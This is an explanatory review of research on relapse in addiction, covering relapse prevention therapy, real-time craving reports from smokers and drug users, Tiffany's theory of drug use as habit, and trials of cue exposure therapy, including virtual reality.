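Therapists usually choose techniques to suit the patient, so the number and order of sessions vary, while researchers running trials tend to use a fixed programme. Marlatt and colleagues advise introducing a few techniques one at a time, because patients can easily feel overwhelmed. A course of therapy might proceed as follows:

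1. **Assessment.** The therapist asks about past lapses and about dreams or fantasies of using again. The patient keeps a diary of urges and lists the immediate and delayed consequences of drinking and of abstaining.
2. **Warning signs.** The patient learns the model and looks for decisions that lead towards trouble. Together they draw a "relapse road map". If arguments with a former spouse are risky, for instance, they work out several ways a meeting could go and where the patient could change course.
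3. **Coping practice.** The patient rehearses refusing a drink, leaving a party or calming down after an argument, often through role play. The therapist sets small goals so that early successes build confidence.
4. **Expectations and urges.** They compare what the patient expects from the drug with what usually happens. In "urge surfing", the patient pictures an urge as a wave and watches it rise and fall without fighting it or acting on it.
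5. **A plan for lapses.** The patient agrees to limit any use and contact the therapist quickly, and carries a card with instructions to stop and leave. They practise treating a lapse as a mistake to learn from.
6. **Daily life.** The patient removes bottles and glasses from the home, and makes room for exercise, hobbies or other pleasures that drinking had displaced.

Many clinics once avoided discussing relapse because they thought doing so would give patients permission to use. Marlatt and colleagues compare the lapse plan to a fire drill, which prepares people for a fire without making one more likely.

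### Whether the therapy works

The first randomised trial, in 1978, assigned 40 inpatients at a US veterans' hospital to skills training, a discussion group or the usual treatment. The skills training group later had fewer days drunk, drank less in total and had shorter periods of drinking.

Kathleen Carroll's 1996 review of 24 randomised trials found that relapse prevention worked better than no treatment and about as well as other active treatments, such as supportive therapy. Larimer and colleagues report that it does not produce higher abstinence rates than other sound treatments, but that patients who relapse often drink less and have fewer problems. A trial that counts any drink as relapse would miss this benefit.

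In 1999 Jennifer Irvin and colleagues combined 26 studies of relapse prevention therapy, with 9,504 participants in total. The average effect on substance use was a correlation of 0.14. If half of all patients do well, this means about 57% would do well with the therapy and 43% without it. The effect was larger for alcohol and for the use of several drugs than for smoking or cocaine, but only three studies covered cocaine. Some studies only compared patients before and after treatment. These tended to show larger effects, partly because people often enter treatment when their problems are at their worst.

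Molly Magill and Lara Ray's 2009 meta-analysis covered cognitive behavioural therapy more broadly, with 53 controlled trials for alcohol and drug problems. The average benefit was small, at 0.15 standard deviations, and fell to about 0.10 after a year. This decline conflicts with Marlatt and Witkiewitz's claim that the advantage of relapse prevention can emerge late, as patients get better at using their new skills. They cite several trials that show this pattern, but it does not seem to hold for cognitive behavioural treatments in general.

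Sarah Bowen and colleagues tested a newer version, mindfulness-based relapse prevention, in a trial published in 2014. It combines the older techniques with meditation, so that patients practise noticing craving and distress without reacting. The researchers randomly assigned 286 people who had completed initial treatment to this programme, standard relapse prevention or the usual aftercare. Over the follow-up, both relapse prevention groups had a 54% lower risk of returning to any drug use, including a single lapse, than the aftercare group, and a 59% lower risk of returning to heavy drinking. Standard relapse prevention delayed first drug use longer than the mindfulness programme did, but after a year the mindfulness group reported fewer days of drug use.

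A later meta-analysis by Sean Grant and colleagues (2017) was less encouraging. Across nine trials with 901 participants, mindfulness-based relapse prevention did not clearly reduce relapse compared with other treatments or usual care. The combined estimate favoured mindfulness but was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

### Whether a therapy can work if its theory is wrong

Relapse prevention therapy works better than no treatment but rarely better than another therapy. This may be because it helps people for reasons its inventors did not intend. Regular meetings, encouragement and a sympathetic listener may all make relapse less likely, and most rival treatments offer them too.

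The theory implies that patients improve because they learn to cope. In a 2003 trial, Mark Litt and colleagues compared cognitive behavioural therapy, which included coping-skills training, with a therapy about relationships, which did not. Patients in both groups did well. Patients with better coping skills after treatment had better outcomes, but the two therapies improved coping by similar amounts. An earlier review of cognitive behavioural treatments for alcohol problems also found little evidence that the treatments worked by improving coping skills.

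These results weaken the claim that skills training has a special effect, but they do not show that coping is unimportant. If two therapies improve coping equally, coping cannot explain a difference in their results, but it could still explain why both work. Researchers may also be measuring coping badly. A patient who convincingly refuses a drink in a role play may want to please the staff, and may not refuse one at a party.

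Similarly, people who expect more pleasure from drinking tend to do worse after treatment, but Marlatt and Witkiewitz acknowledge that there is very little evidence that changing these expectations reduces drinking.

The failure of the eight categories matters less to therapists than to researchers, because a therapist and patient can plan for an argument without agreeing on whether to code it as anger or conflict. It matters more to therapists that causes vary from one lapse to the next. A patient who drank after an argument last year may next drink at a celebration, and sessions spent mostly on rehearsing arguments may not prepare the patient for that. Skills that apply in many situations, and a plan for the hours after a first drink, depend less on correctly predicting what will cause the next lapse.

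## Craving, habit and the hours before a lapse

People often misremember what led to a lapse, so since the 1990s researchers have also asked people trying to stop using a drug to record their craving, mood and surroundings several times a day. In these records, craving tends to rise in the hours before drug use. It is harder to say whether the craving causes the use. In 1990 the psychologist Stephen Tiffany argued that experienced users take drugs largely out of habit and crave them mainly when something interrupts the habit.

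### Reports from daily life

Ecological momentary assessment (EMA) collects repeated reports from people in real time during daily life. A phone or handheld computer prompts them at random moments to answer a few questions, and in most studies they also report whenever they use the drug. In *Ecological momentary assessment and mediation analyses*, participants answered short surveys at random times around midday, in the afternoon and in the evening for two weeks, with an hour to respond to each. They rated, for example, how happy they felt and how much they craved alcohol or drugs, either at that moment or in the past 15 minutes.

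Daily diaries depend more on memory. In *Influence of real-world cue exposure and mood states on drinking*, people with alcohol use disorder reported the previous day's mood, craving, alcohol cues and drinking. Someone who drank in the evening may later remember the afternoon's craving as stronger than it was.

Random prompts also give researchers a record of ordinary moments, which interviews about a lapse lack. Suppose smokers were with other smokers during 40% of their lapses. If they were also with other smokers at 40% of random prompts, being with other smokers had no connection with lapsing. If the figure for random prompts was 10%, such company was four times as common during lapses as at other times. An interview only about the lapse would produce the same 40% in both cases.

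In a 1996 study of first lapses, Saul Shiffman and colleagues compared lapses, temptations and randomly prompted moments among people who had just quit smoking. This design can separate what tempts people from what makes them give in. Suppose participants report stress at 20% of random prompts, 50% of temptations and 50% of lapses. Stress would then be associated with temptation, but it would not help explain why some temptations end in smoking. If cigarettes were within reach in 30% of temptations and 80% of lapses, their availability might explain why.

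EMA can also reveal habits that people do not describe accurately. In 2007 Shiffman and colleagues published a study of 214 smokers who had recorded their smoking and mood before they quit. The records of how much they smoked when in a bad mood predicted their first lapse, but questionnaires did not.

### Smokers before a lapse

In *Negative Affect and Smoking Lapses* (2004), Shiffman and Andrew Waters used reports from 215 smokers to test whether stress and bad moods come before a lapse. Day-to-day changes in stress or mood did not predict a lapse the next day. On the day of a lapse, mood was getting worse hours beforehand, but only before lapses that the smokers blamed on stress or a bad mood.

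The result suggests that a quick drop in mood matters more than a bad week. Smokers' explanations also had some basis, since their earlier reports agreed with them. But a person who has felt miserable all afternoon will naturally blame misery for a cigarette, whether or not it was the cause. In another EMA study, of 79 smokers, the time scale was similar. Worsening mood predicted a higher risk of a lapse up to 12 hours later, but not 24 hours later.

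Perski, Kwasnicka and colleagues (2023), in *Within‐person associations between psychological and contextual factors and lapse incidence in smokers*, reviewed 61 EMA studies of people trying to quit and combined results from 19 of them, which they reported as odds ratios. The odds of a lapse are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 5% chance means odds of 5 to 95. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds to 10 to 95, a chance of about 9.5%. The last column of the table shows what each result would mean for a smoker who otherwise has a 5% chance of lapsing before the next report.

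| What the smoker reported | Odds ratio for a lapse | 95% confidence interval | Chance of a lapse, if otherwise 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental and social cues, such as available cigarettes or other smokers | 4.53 | 2.02–10.16 | 19% |
| Craving | 1.71 | 1.34–2.18 | 8% |
| Negative feelings, such as stress, sadness or anger | 1.10 | 0.98–1.24 | 5.5% |

The figure for cues is the least certain. It falls to 2.74 when some very large results from one research team are excluded, and there were signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Having cigarettes available also makes smoking possible, so some of the association would remain even if the sight of a packet had no effect on anyone's wish to smoke.

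Negative feelings had little effect on average, although many patients name them as the main reason for a lapse. An average can hide a strong effect on a minority of lapses, such as those that smokers in Shiffman and Waters's study blamed on a bad mood. The reports may also have been too infrequent to capture feelings that arose shortly before a lapse. Perski and colleagues cite evidence that lapses tend to occur within about 11 minutes of an acute bout of craving, but the reports in their analysis were typically four hours apart. A smoker could report feeling calm at noon, have an argument at two, smoke ten minutes later and not report again until four.

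The studies were also missing many reports. Participants typically answered about 77% of prompts, and 54 of the 61 studies were rated weak on how they handled the missing reports. People may be least likely to answer when they are drunk, upset or already smoking, which are the moments that matter most. Many of the results also relied on a single report for both the lapse and the craving or mood linked to it. A person who has just smoked may describe the earlier craving in a way that explains why they smoked.

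Even so, EMA can detect influences that laboratory tests miss. In one study, smokers who were trying to quit answered 9,271 random prompts. Their odds of craving were nearly twice as high when they had seen a smoking cue. Clinic tests of how strongly smoking cues drew their attention did not predict how often they noticed those cues in daily life or how much they craved cigarettes.

### Cocaine and heroin users

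Epstein, Willner-Reid and colleagues (2009) extended the method to people who used cocaine and heroin. They gave handheld devices to 114 outpatients on methadone, who carried them for an average of 131 days. The researchers examined reports of mood and 12 possible triggers from the five hours before each episode of craving or drug use.

Most of the triggers became more common over the five hours before cocaine use. Patients increasingly reported that they had seen the drug, felt tempted "out of the blue", wanted to see what would happen if they used, or were in a good mood. Wanting to see what would happen closely matches Marlatt's category of testing personal control. Before heroin craving, patients more often felt sad or angry. Few of the triggers reliably preceded cocaine craving or heroin use.

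This pattern does not fit a simple chain in which a trigger causes craving and craving causes use. In such a chain, the triggers that preceded cocaine use should also have preceded cocaine craving. The discrepancy may arise partly because patients who craved cocaine and then took it reported only the use. The craving reports would then come mostly from occasions when patients did not take the drug.

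A related study avoided this problem by asking for craving ratings at random moments. It included 112 cocaine users on methadone, who answered two to five prompts a day, reported each time they used cocaine, and gave urine samples three times a week. Their cocaine craving rose during the five hours before use. It was also higher in periods when urine tests confirmed cocaine use than in periods when they confirmed abstinence. Heroin craving did not follow this pattern, so the patients were not simply giving higher ratings to everything before they used cocaine. Their happiness did not rise either, which casts some doubt on the earlier finding about good moods.

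In a later study, outpatients taking methadone or a similar medicine reported their mood, stress and craving by smartphone for up to 16 weeks, and 149 of them reported at least one lapse. In the hours before a lapse, negative mood and craving for opioids and cocaine rose, but background stress did not. Afterwards, craving stayed high, and the patients felt no better and no less stressed. The researchers grouped the reports by the hour, so they could have missed a few minutes of relief.

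Craving also rose before stressful events in this study, so craving and stress were not independent. A patient who already craves a drug may be quicker to find a delay or a remark stressful. Researchers who asked only about stress could then mistake part of craving's effect for an effect of stress.

### Tiffany's argument about habit

In most theories of the 1980s, craving was the link between a drug cue and drug use. In these theories, a drinker sees a bar, the sight makes him crave alcohol, and the craving makes him go in. In *A cognitive model of drug urges and drug-use behavior* (1990), Tiffany concluded that the evidence for this was not strong and proposed that drug use and craving depend on different mental processes.

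Skills become automatic with practice. A learner driver has to concentrate on every gear change, but after years of practice can drive home while thinking about something else. Automatic actions are fast, take little effort, start in response to familiar surroundings and are hard to stop once they have begun. Getting and taking a drug is also a sequence of actions that people may repeat thousands of times. Tiffany (1999), in *Cognitive Concepts of Craving*, describes a drinker who has stopped at the same bar after work for years and walks in without thinking, despite having resolved to quit.

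In this theory, craving appears when the sequence starts but cannot finish. Sometimes the obstacle is external, as when a drinker finds the bar closed for remodelling, has to think about where else to go, and only then feels frustration and a strong desire for a drink. For someone trying to abstain, the obstacle is their own effort to stop. Familiar places keep setting off parts of the old routine, and holding it back takes attention. Craving is part of this slow, deliberate thinking, so it competes with other demands on attention.

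Several predictions follow:

- People can use a drug, and even relapse, without craving it.
- Craving should increase when something blocks drug use that would otherwise have gone ahead.
- Craving should make other mental tasks harder.
- People trying to abstain should be more likely to give in when work or family problems also demand their attention.

The prediction about other mental tasks has good experimental support. In one study, inpatients with alcoholism had to press a button whenever they heard a brief sound. They responded more slowly when they had a glass of their favourite drink with them than when they had a glass of water. But slower responses do not always go with stronger craving. Tiffany lists other possible explanations for the slowing, such as that the drink draws attention or brings back upsetting memories.

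Tiffany relied mainly on weak correlations to support the claim that people can use a drug without craving it. In laboratory studies, the amount of alcohol that people with alcoholism drank was only weakly related to the craving they reported. *A cognitive processing model of alcohol craving* likewise reports only modest relationships between craving, drug use and bodily responses. These weak correlations don't prove the claim, because a brief rating may measure craving badly.

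Tiffany also argued that people rarely name craving as a major direct cause of relapse. Some later evidence conflicts with this, including the Irish interviews with opioid patients, in which craving was one of the two most common explanations for a lapse. The evidence on both sides depends on people's memories, so it is weak.

### What would refute the theory

EMA offers a more direct test because it records craving close to the time of a lapse. Catley, O'Connell and Shiffman (2000), in *Absentminded lapses during smoking cessation*, searched the records of smokers trying to quit for lapses with little or no urge to smoke. A few clear cases are enough to show that craving isn't necessary for a lapse, but habit could be a common explanation of relapse only if such cases made up a substantial share of lapses.

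Evidence that craving came before practically every use of a drug, including use by people who faced no obstacle and did not try to resist, would count against the theory. So would evidence that blocking a practised smoker's access to cigarettes did not increase craving. Witteman and colleagues' patients watched alcohol advertisements in a clinic where they could not drink, yet their craving ratings were low, which seems to conflict with the prediction that blocked access increases craving. Tiffany could reply that a foreign beer advertisement on a clinic screen does not set off the routine of going for a drink, so there was nothing to block.

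A correlation between craving and later lapses does not refute the theory. The theory predicts that people trying to abstain will crave the drug when a familiar situation sets off the old routine, which is also when they are most likely to lapse. Craving would then predict lapses even if it played no part in causing them.

The cocaine records are harder to explain with Tiffany's theory, because craving also rose in periods when patients were regularly using. But they were in treatment, and many may have been trying not to use. A cocaine user must usually also find money and a seller, unlike a smoker who already has cigarettes. In Tiffany's theory, these are obstacles that should produce craving. The theory can therefore explain the result, but only if almost any effort or delay counts as an obstacle, which makes it difficult to test outside a laboratory.

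### How well craving predicts drug use

The most comprehensive estimate comes from a 2022 meta-analysis of 656 results from 237 studies with 51,788 participants. In every study, researchers measured drug cues or craving first and drug use later. The cue and craving measures covered exposure to drug cues, bodily or brain responses to cues, craving in response to cues, and craving without any cue.

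Higher cue and craving measures were associated with higher odds of later drug use or relapse (odds ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.94 to 2.15). For relapse alone, defined as any use by a person who had been abstinent, the odds ratio was 1.72. The lower figure is more relevant to people leaving treatment, because many of the other studies measured how much current users drank or smoked.

For a person who otherwise has a 5% chance of lapsing on a given day, the results mean the following:

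| Estimate | Odds ratio | Daily chance of a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| All drug use and relapse | 2.05 | 9.7% |
| Relapse only | 1.72 | 8.3% |
| All drug use and relapse, corrected for missing studies | 1.31 | 6.5% |

The corrected estimate allows for the possibility that researchers published strong results more often than weak ones. Small studies are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. In this literature, too few fell on the low side. The correction, known as trim and fill, added 114 imaginary studies to restore the balance and recalculated the average.

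The correction may be too large, because results can also be lopsided when small studies use different methods or more severely addicted participants. The true average could lie between 1.31 and 2.05. The researchers also calculated that it would take 180,092 unpublished studies with null results to make the association disappear. This is evidence that some association exists, but it is little help in estimating its size.

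The odds ratios are for a one-unit increase in the measure of cues or craving. The studies used different measures, so the size of a unit varies between them, and the percentages in the table show only roughly how strong the association is. The correlation is about 0.2, which means differences in craving account for around 4% of the variation in drug use. More than half of the results came from nicotine studies, and only nine studies covered opioids.

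Craving in response to a drug cue was a stronger predictor (odds ratio 3.01) than craving measured without one (2.16). A single question about craving predicted about as well as a longer questionnaire. Results still vary between individual studies. Witteman and colleagues found no link between cue-induced craving and relapse in their own patients. They cite two earlier alcohol studies that did find one, and a third in which patients' salivation in response to alcohol predicted their drinking but their reported craving did not.

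### Why same-day craving predicts best

The odds ratio linking craving to drug use was 2.37 when researchers measured both on the same day. It was 1.63 when they measured use a day to a month later, 1.64 at one to six months and 1.73 after more than six months. Craving can rise and fall within hours, and a lapse can follow within minutes. A craving rating is therefore useful for predicting drug use in the next hour, but not very useful for predicting it on a particular evening months later.

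The association does not keep shrinking after the first day, which suggests that craving ratings also reflect more lasting differences between people. People who crave a drug more than others do on most days may have a more severe addiction, live with other users or have less reason to stop. A study of 190 people in treatment for opioid use disorder found that opioid use was associated both with a person's usual level of craving and with rises above that level.

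A person's usual level of craving is more useful for deciding whether they need help, while moment-to-moment changes are better for timing it. Most of the results that Perski and colleagues collected did not separate the two. Some apparent warning signs in the hours before a lapse may therefore only identify smokers who were likely to lapse anyway.

### How habit and craving can both contribute

Tiffany's theory and the evidence on craving conflict less than they first appear to. With an odds ratio of about 2, many lapses can still happen with little craving, and many strong cravings can pass without a lapse. Some people may reach for a cigarette before they notice what they are doing, while others struggle for an hour and then give in, and the same person can do both in the same week.

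Craving may even make absent-minded lapses more likely by weakening attention. In one experiment, smokers who craved a cigarette zoned out more than three times as often as other smokers, and were less likely to notice that their minds had wandered. A person in that state could accept a cigarette from a friend out of habit and be slow to realise it.

### Why prediction does not establish cause

A drug cue could cause craving and drug use separately. Imagine 1,000 evenings in the life of a man who has quit smoking. On 100 of them, someone leaves an open packet of cigarettes on the table, and he has a 30% chance of smoking whether or not he craves a cigarette. On the other 900 evenings the chance is 3%, again regardless of craving. He craves a cigarette on 80 of the evenings with a packet and 180 of those without one. He will then smoke on about 11% of the evenings when he has a craving and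 4% of the evenings when he does not, even though craving does not affect whether he smokes.

Expecting to use a drug can also cause craving. A man who has arranged to meet a dealer at six may crave cocaine at five because he knows he will soon have it. A researcher who saw only his craving ratings would conclude that the craving led to the purchase.

The evidence that cues themselves affect drug use is stronger, because researchers can decide who sees them. In 34 of the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis, people saw either drug cues or neutral cues, and their drug use was higher after the drug cues (odds ratio 2.28). But we can't tell from this whether the cues made people crave the drug or set off a habit. Researchers can only change craving indirectly, with a cue or a medicine, either of which may also affect drug use in other ways.

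### Medicines that reduce craving

If craving causes drinking, medicines that reduce craving more should generally also reduce drinking more. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Medication effects on cue‐induced craving in the human laboratory*, tested this using 36 laboratory studies of how medicines affect craving after alcohol cues and 139 clinical trials of how medicines affect drinking. The researchers checked whether the medicines that did best in the laboratory also did best in the trials, using six measures of drinking.

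They found a link for one of the six measures, the share of patients who returned to heavy drinking. The slope was 1.06, so an extra tenth of a standard deviation of benefit for craving went with about an extra tenth for heavy drinking. The estimate is very imprecise because it depends on only seven medicines. Its p-value was 0.04 in a one-sided test, which considers only the predicted direction, and 0.09 in a two-sided test. If the six measures were independent and there were no real effects, the chance of at least one one-sided result below 0.05 would be about one in four. The measures overlap, so the actual chance is probably somewhat lower, but one borderline result out of six is weak support.

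The analysis found no link between craving and the share of patients who returned to any drinking. If craving usually caused the first drink, a link should have appeared here. Craving may have more influence on whether a person continues after the first drink, but the data are too limited to say.

Even a strong link would leave some doubt about whether reduced craving leads to less heavy drinking, because a medicine that makes alcohol less pleasant might reduce each separately. The comparison is also between medicines, so it cannot show whether the patients whose craving fell were the ones who drank less. In the guanfacine trial in opioid patients, craving fell but relapse did not, which is another reason not to judge a medicine by craving alone.

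### Predicting a lapse from phone reports

If the reports a phone collects predict a lapse, the phone can warn of it even when no one knows the cause. David Epstein, who led the cocaine and heroin study, told PsychiatryOnline in 2009 that a handheld computer might one day learn which patterns of behaviour are risky for its owner and adjust its advice accordingly. Working towards this, Perski, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Lapses in Smokers Attempting to Stop*, trained machine-learning models on data from a popular quit-smoking app, and the models could distinguish lapses from other moments.

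Lapses are easier to recognise in a set of reports than to predict in time to prevent them. Since a lapse can follow a trigger within minutes, questions sent to a person's phone every four hours will often arrive too late. More frequent questions would help, but people tire of them and stop answering.

False alarms are another problem, because most periods do not end in a lapse. Suppose a smoker lapses in 2% of four-hour periods, and a model flags 80% of those periods but also 10% of the others. In 1,000 periods there are 20 lapses, and the model gives 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones. Only about one warning in seven is right, although the model seems accurate. That may be acceptable if the warning is a brief message, but not if it brings a call from a nurse.

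A useful prediction also has to lead to advice that works. *The Craving-Manager smartphone app designed to diagnose substance use/addictive disorders* (Serre, Moriceau and colleagues, 2023) sets out a randomised trial for 274 people on waiting lists at six French addiction centres. For four weeks, half would use an app that asks about craving and personal triggers and responds with advice based on cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness. The other half would use a version that only asks the questions. In planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 20% of the first group and 5% of the second would cut how often they used the drug by at least a fifth.

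Giving both groups the same questions makes sense because recording one's own drug use may itself reduce it. The trial can test whether the advice helps, but a good result would not prove that it helped by lowering craving, because the app also encourages people to avoid or plan for risky situations, which could prevent a lapse that begins as a habit. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to advice about either riding out a craving or changing their route home, then compare how often each group lapsed with and without craving beforehand.

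## Why exposure to drug cues in the clinic has helped so little

In cue exposure therapy, patients repeatedly look at, handle or smell things they associate with a drug, without taking the drug. Therapists hope to extinguish the patients' responses to these cues. The reasoning has three premises:

1. Drug cues produce craving and other responses that lead people to relapse.
2. People learn these responses because the cues have often accompanied the drug.
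3. Learned responses weaken when the cue appears and the drug does not follow.

If people learn their responses to drug cues, repeated exposure to the cues without the drug should weaken those responses and prevent relapse. The argument also assumes that the weaker response will last and carry over from the clinic to daily life. Research on cue reactivity supports the claim that the responses are learned, so the other steps are more open to doubt.

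### What happens in a session

In *Applying extinction research and theory to cue-exposure addiction treatments*, Conklin and Tiffany (2002) reviewed 18 studies of cue-exposure therapy. Patients had 2 to 35 sessions, usually with 10 to 60 minutes of exposure in each. They handled drug equipment, watched videos of drug use or imagined a situation in which they used to take the drug. Exposure to a cue ended after a fixed time, when the patient finished a task such as preparing a heroin syringe, or when craving fell to half its peak.

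Some newer programmes add coping skills to cue exposure. *A Mobile Phone App Featuring Cue Exposure Therapy As Aftercare* (Mellentin, Nielsen and colleagues, 2019) describes one used at a Danish alcohol clinic. Patients learn to wait for an urge to pass, think about the harm drinking does or the benefits of sobriety, or have something else to eat or drink. They then face their favourite alcoholic drink and use one of these skills when their craving peaks. If such a programme works, the benefit may come from practising the skills rather than from extinction.

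### Results of the trials

Conklin and Tiffany combined nine trials that had comparison groups. Exposure improved abstinence or reduced drug use by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.28). All four alcohol trials favoured exposure, by 0.17 to 0.73, while all four smoking trials favoured the comparison group, by 0.03 to 0.52. The one opioid trial showed almost no difference. Many of the smokers kept smoking during treatment, so a cigarette could still follow the cues that therapists were trying to extinguish.

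Two later meta-analyses covered only alcohol. *Cue exposure therapy for the treatment of alcohol use disorders* (Mellentin, Skøt and colleagues, 2017) included seven trials, and *The efficacy of cue exposure therapy on alcohol use disorders* (Kiyak, Simonetti and colleagues, 2023) included eleven. The table shows their results at around six months, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean exposure did better.

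| Outcome | Mellentin and colleagues | Kiyak and colleagues | Kiyak and colleagues, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer drinking days | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.48) | 0.30 (0.06 to 0.54) | 0.22 (−0.11 to 0.56) |
| Fewer drinks per day | 0.16 (−0.19 to 0.52) | 0.35 (−0.03 to 0.72) | 0.18 (−0.63 to 0.99) |

If the standard deviation is ten drinking days a month, an effect of 0.2 means two fewer drinking days a month. Even this small benefit is uncertain. In Kiyak and colleagues' analysis, much of the effect on drinks per day comes from one Indian trial, and without that trial the effect falls to 0.14. The odds of relapse, defined here as starting to drink again, were lower after exposure (odds ratio 0.58), but the confidence interval of 0.29 to 1.15 includes 1, which would mean no effect.

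The benefit also varied with the comparison treatment. In the 2017 meta-analysis, exposure had no advantage in drinks per day in the four trials that compared it with cognitive behavioural therapy. It had an advantage of 0.50 in two trials that added coping skills to exposure and compared the combination with relaxation and meditation or with daily contact with staff. Either the coping skills or the weaker comparison could explain the better result.

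The Danish trial tested exposure with coping skills as aftercare for 164 people who had just finished three months of treatment, including cognitive behavioural therapy. Researchers randomly assigned them to four two-hour group sessions, a phone app with videos of alcoholic drinks, or the usual single follow-up appointment. Abstinence fell from 71% to 44% over six months, and the three groups did not differ in drinking or craving. The researchers had planned to recruit 300 people, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

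Exposure may even do harm. Thaysen-Petersen, Hammerum and colleagues (2025), in *The efficacy of conventional and technology assisted cue exposure therapy*, describe a heroin trial in which patients relapsed much more often after exposure than after psychotherapy. This one trial had a high risk of bias, but it is a reason for caution with opioid patients.

### Whether extinction stays in the clinic or fades

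Conklin and Tiffany's first explanation for the poor results is renewal when patients go home. The rat experiments make this plausible, but the human evidence is less supportive. The 2017 meta-analysis cites two studies that tested people with alcohol problems in more than one setting after extinction, and neither found that craving returned. Perhaps people encounter alcohol in so many places that what they learn about it is less tied to any one place. But these studies measured craving, so they do not rule out a return to drinking.

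Extinguished responses can also return with time alone, which psychologists call spontaneous recovery. In one experiment that Conklin and Tiffany cite, rats responded again eight days after extinction. Corty and Coon, in *The extinction of naturally occurring conditioned reactions in psychoactive substance users*, found the same effect in drug users. As a harmless stand-in for a drug cue, they used the sight of a lemon, which makes people salivate. This response faded with repeated exposure and later recovered.

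Conklin and Tiffany recommend leaving gaps between exposures, so that the response can recover and therapists can extinguish it again. But Corty and Coon found more extinction when exposures came close together. Both could be right if close spacing produces faster extinction and wide spacing makes it last longer.

If fading were the main problem, exposure should help most just after treatment and less later. The alcohol trials don't show this pattern. The 2017 meta-analysis found no benefit at three months and a small one at six, although only two trials contributed to the earlier figures.

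### Unsuitable cues and virtual reality

Exposure to drug cues in the clinic may help so little because the cues are too simple. A bottle on a desk, for example, lacks the company and surroundings of a bar. Brobbin, Lowry and colleagues (2025), in *Cocaine Cues Used in Experimental Research*, found that 71% of 235 studies used only one type of cue, such as pictures. Most of these studies were not treatment trials, but therapists have often used similarly simple cues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of virtual reality-based cue exposure therapy on craving and physiological responses*, attribute the therapy's disputed results to clinics presenting only one or two cues at a time.

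When cues provoke little craving, exposure has little response to extinguish. During exposure in the Danish trial, craving typically rose by 2.25 points out of 10 in the group sessions and by only 0.19 with the app. Virtual reality can surround a patient with drinks, people and music. In *Craving induction through virtual reality cue-exposure for patients with alcohol dependence*, Tsamitros and colleagues (2024) gave 21 inpatients one such session. Their craving rose, and 20 minutes afterwards it was no longer significantly above its starting level. This shows that virtual cues can provoke craving, but without a comparison group the study can't show that they treat it.

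Thaysen-Petersen and colleagues reviewed 44 controlled trials and counted how many favoured exposure over the comparison treatment:

| Type of exposure | Greater fall in craving | Greater fall in drug use |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 17% of 12 trials | 38% of 13 trials |
| With technology, mostly virtual reality | 60% of 15 trials | 80% of 10 trials |

These figures look promising for virtual reality, but they count favourable trials and don't measure the size of the benefit. None of the 44 trials reported an effect size for craving, and only one, a trial of conventional exposure, reported one for drug use. Only two trials had a low risk of bias. One was the Danish trial. In the other, craving fell less in patients who saw pictures of their favourite drinks than in those who saw pictures of a cleaning product.

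Realistic surroundings have not helped much in conventional therapy either. One research team held sessions in a room that resembled a bar, and the comparison group drank less afterwards. Another accompanied heroin users to places they associated with the drug, but six of the 18 patients could not complete the exposure because of safety concerns. Neither team found that exposure reduced craving more than the comparison treatment did. But both comparison groups received cognitive behavioural therapy, which would have made an extra benefit hard to detect.

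Larger trials could settle the question. *Virtual Reality–Based Cue Exposure and Aversion Therapy for Alcohol Dependence* (Zhao, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared virtual exposure, virtual aversion therapy, the two combined, and a control, but only 20 men in each group completed the trial. To reliably detect even a fall in relapse from 60% to 40%, researchers would need about 95 people per group. The combined sessions also lasted about twice as long as the others, so any advantage of combining the treatments could come from the extra time. *Virtual reality interventions in the assessment and treatment of alcohol use disorder* (2025) lists published plans for two larger treatment trials, with 156 and 102 patients.

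### Leaving out the drug

Patients in cue exposure therapy usually don't take the drug. Conklin and Tiffany compare this to removing the lever from a rat's box and extinguishing only its response to the light. The rat may stop reacting to the light, but it hasn't learned that pressing the lever no longer works, so it presses again when the lever returns. Smelling whisky also does nothing to extinguish the response to the feeling of a first drink.

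In 1979 Charles O'Brien and colleagues tried to extinguish drug taking itself by having heroin users inject either salt water or heroin whose effects naltrexone blocked. The patients found this so frustrating that they refused to continue after a few sessions. Even if they had persisted, they might have learned only that heroin does not work while they are taking naltrexone, because people may notice naltrexone's own effects.

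Alcohol researchers have instead given patients a small drink and asked them to resist a second. Four trials compared this kind of exposure with cognitive behavioural therapy and measured how much patients later drank. One favoured exposure, two found no difference and one favoured cognitive behavioural therapy. Adding the bodily cues of a first drink has therefore not clearly made exposure therapy more effective.

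### Whether cues matter less than supposed

The two trials in which exposure with coping skills reduced drinking found no effect on craving in response to alcohol cues. The patients probably drank less for a reason other than reduced craving, such as better coping. The Danish results complicate that explanation, because patients in both exposure groups used coping skills more at the end of treatment but did not drink less.

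Craving often falls without exposure therapy. Thaysen-Petersen and colleagues could compare craving before and after treatment in 30 trials, and in 17 of them it fell in both the exposure and comparison groups. Tiffany's theory of habit suggests that craving ratings may miss automatic responses, so exposure therapy could in principle affect drinking without changing the ratings. In that case, therapists could not use falling craving as a sign that the therapy was working.

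Cues could also contribute to relapse but matter too little for exposure treatment to help much. Suppose that 60% of patients relapse, that 30% of those relapses would not happen without cues, and that exposure prevents half of that 30%. The relapse rate would fall only to 51%. A trial would need nearly 500 people per group to detect this difference reliably, but the trials in the 2025 review had 65 participants on average.

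The premise that cues lead to relapse therefore seems too strong to base treatment on. The assumption that extinction carries over to daily life is also doubtful, but so far the evidence against it comes mainly from rats.

### Attempts to make extinction last

Exposing patients to cues in several settings might help. In some rat experiments, extinction in several new settings reduced renewal in the old one. In one experiment, however, this worked only when extinction took place in more settings than the original learning had. It would be hard to do this for a smoker who has smoked in dozens of places.

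Conklin and Tiffany also suggest giving patients a small, unfamiliar object during extinction sessions, which they can carry afterwards and take out before a risky situation. Rosenthal and Kutlu (2014) adapted the idea for phones in *Translation of associative learning models into extinction reminders delivered via mobile phones*. But in the rat experiments on alcohol, such reminders did not help once the drug was available again.

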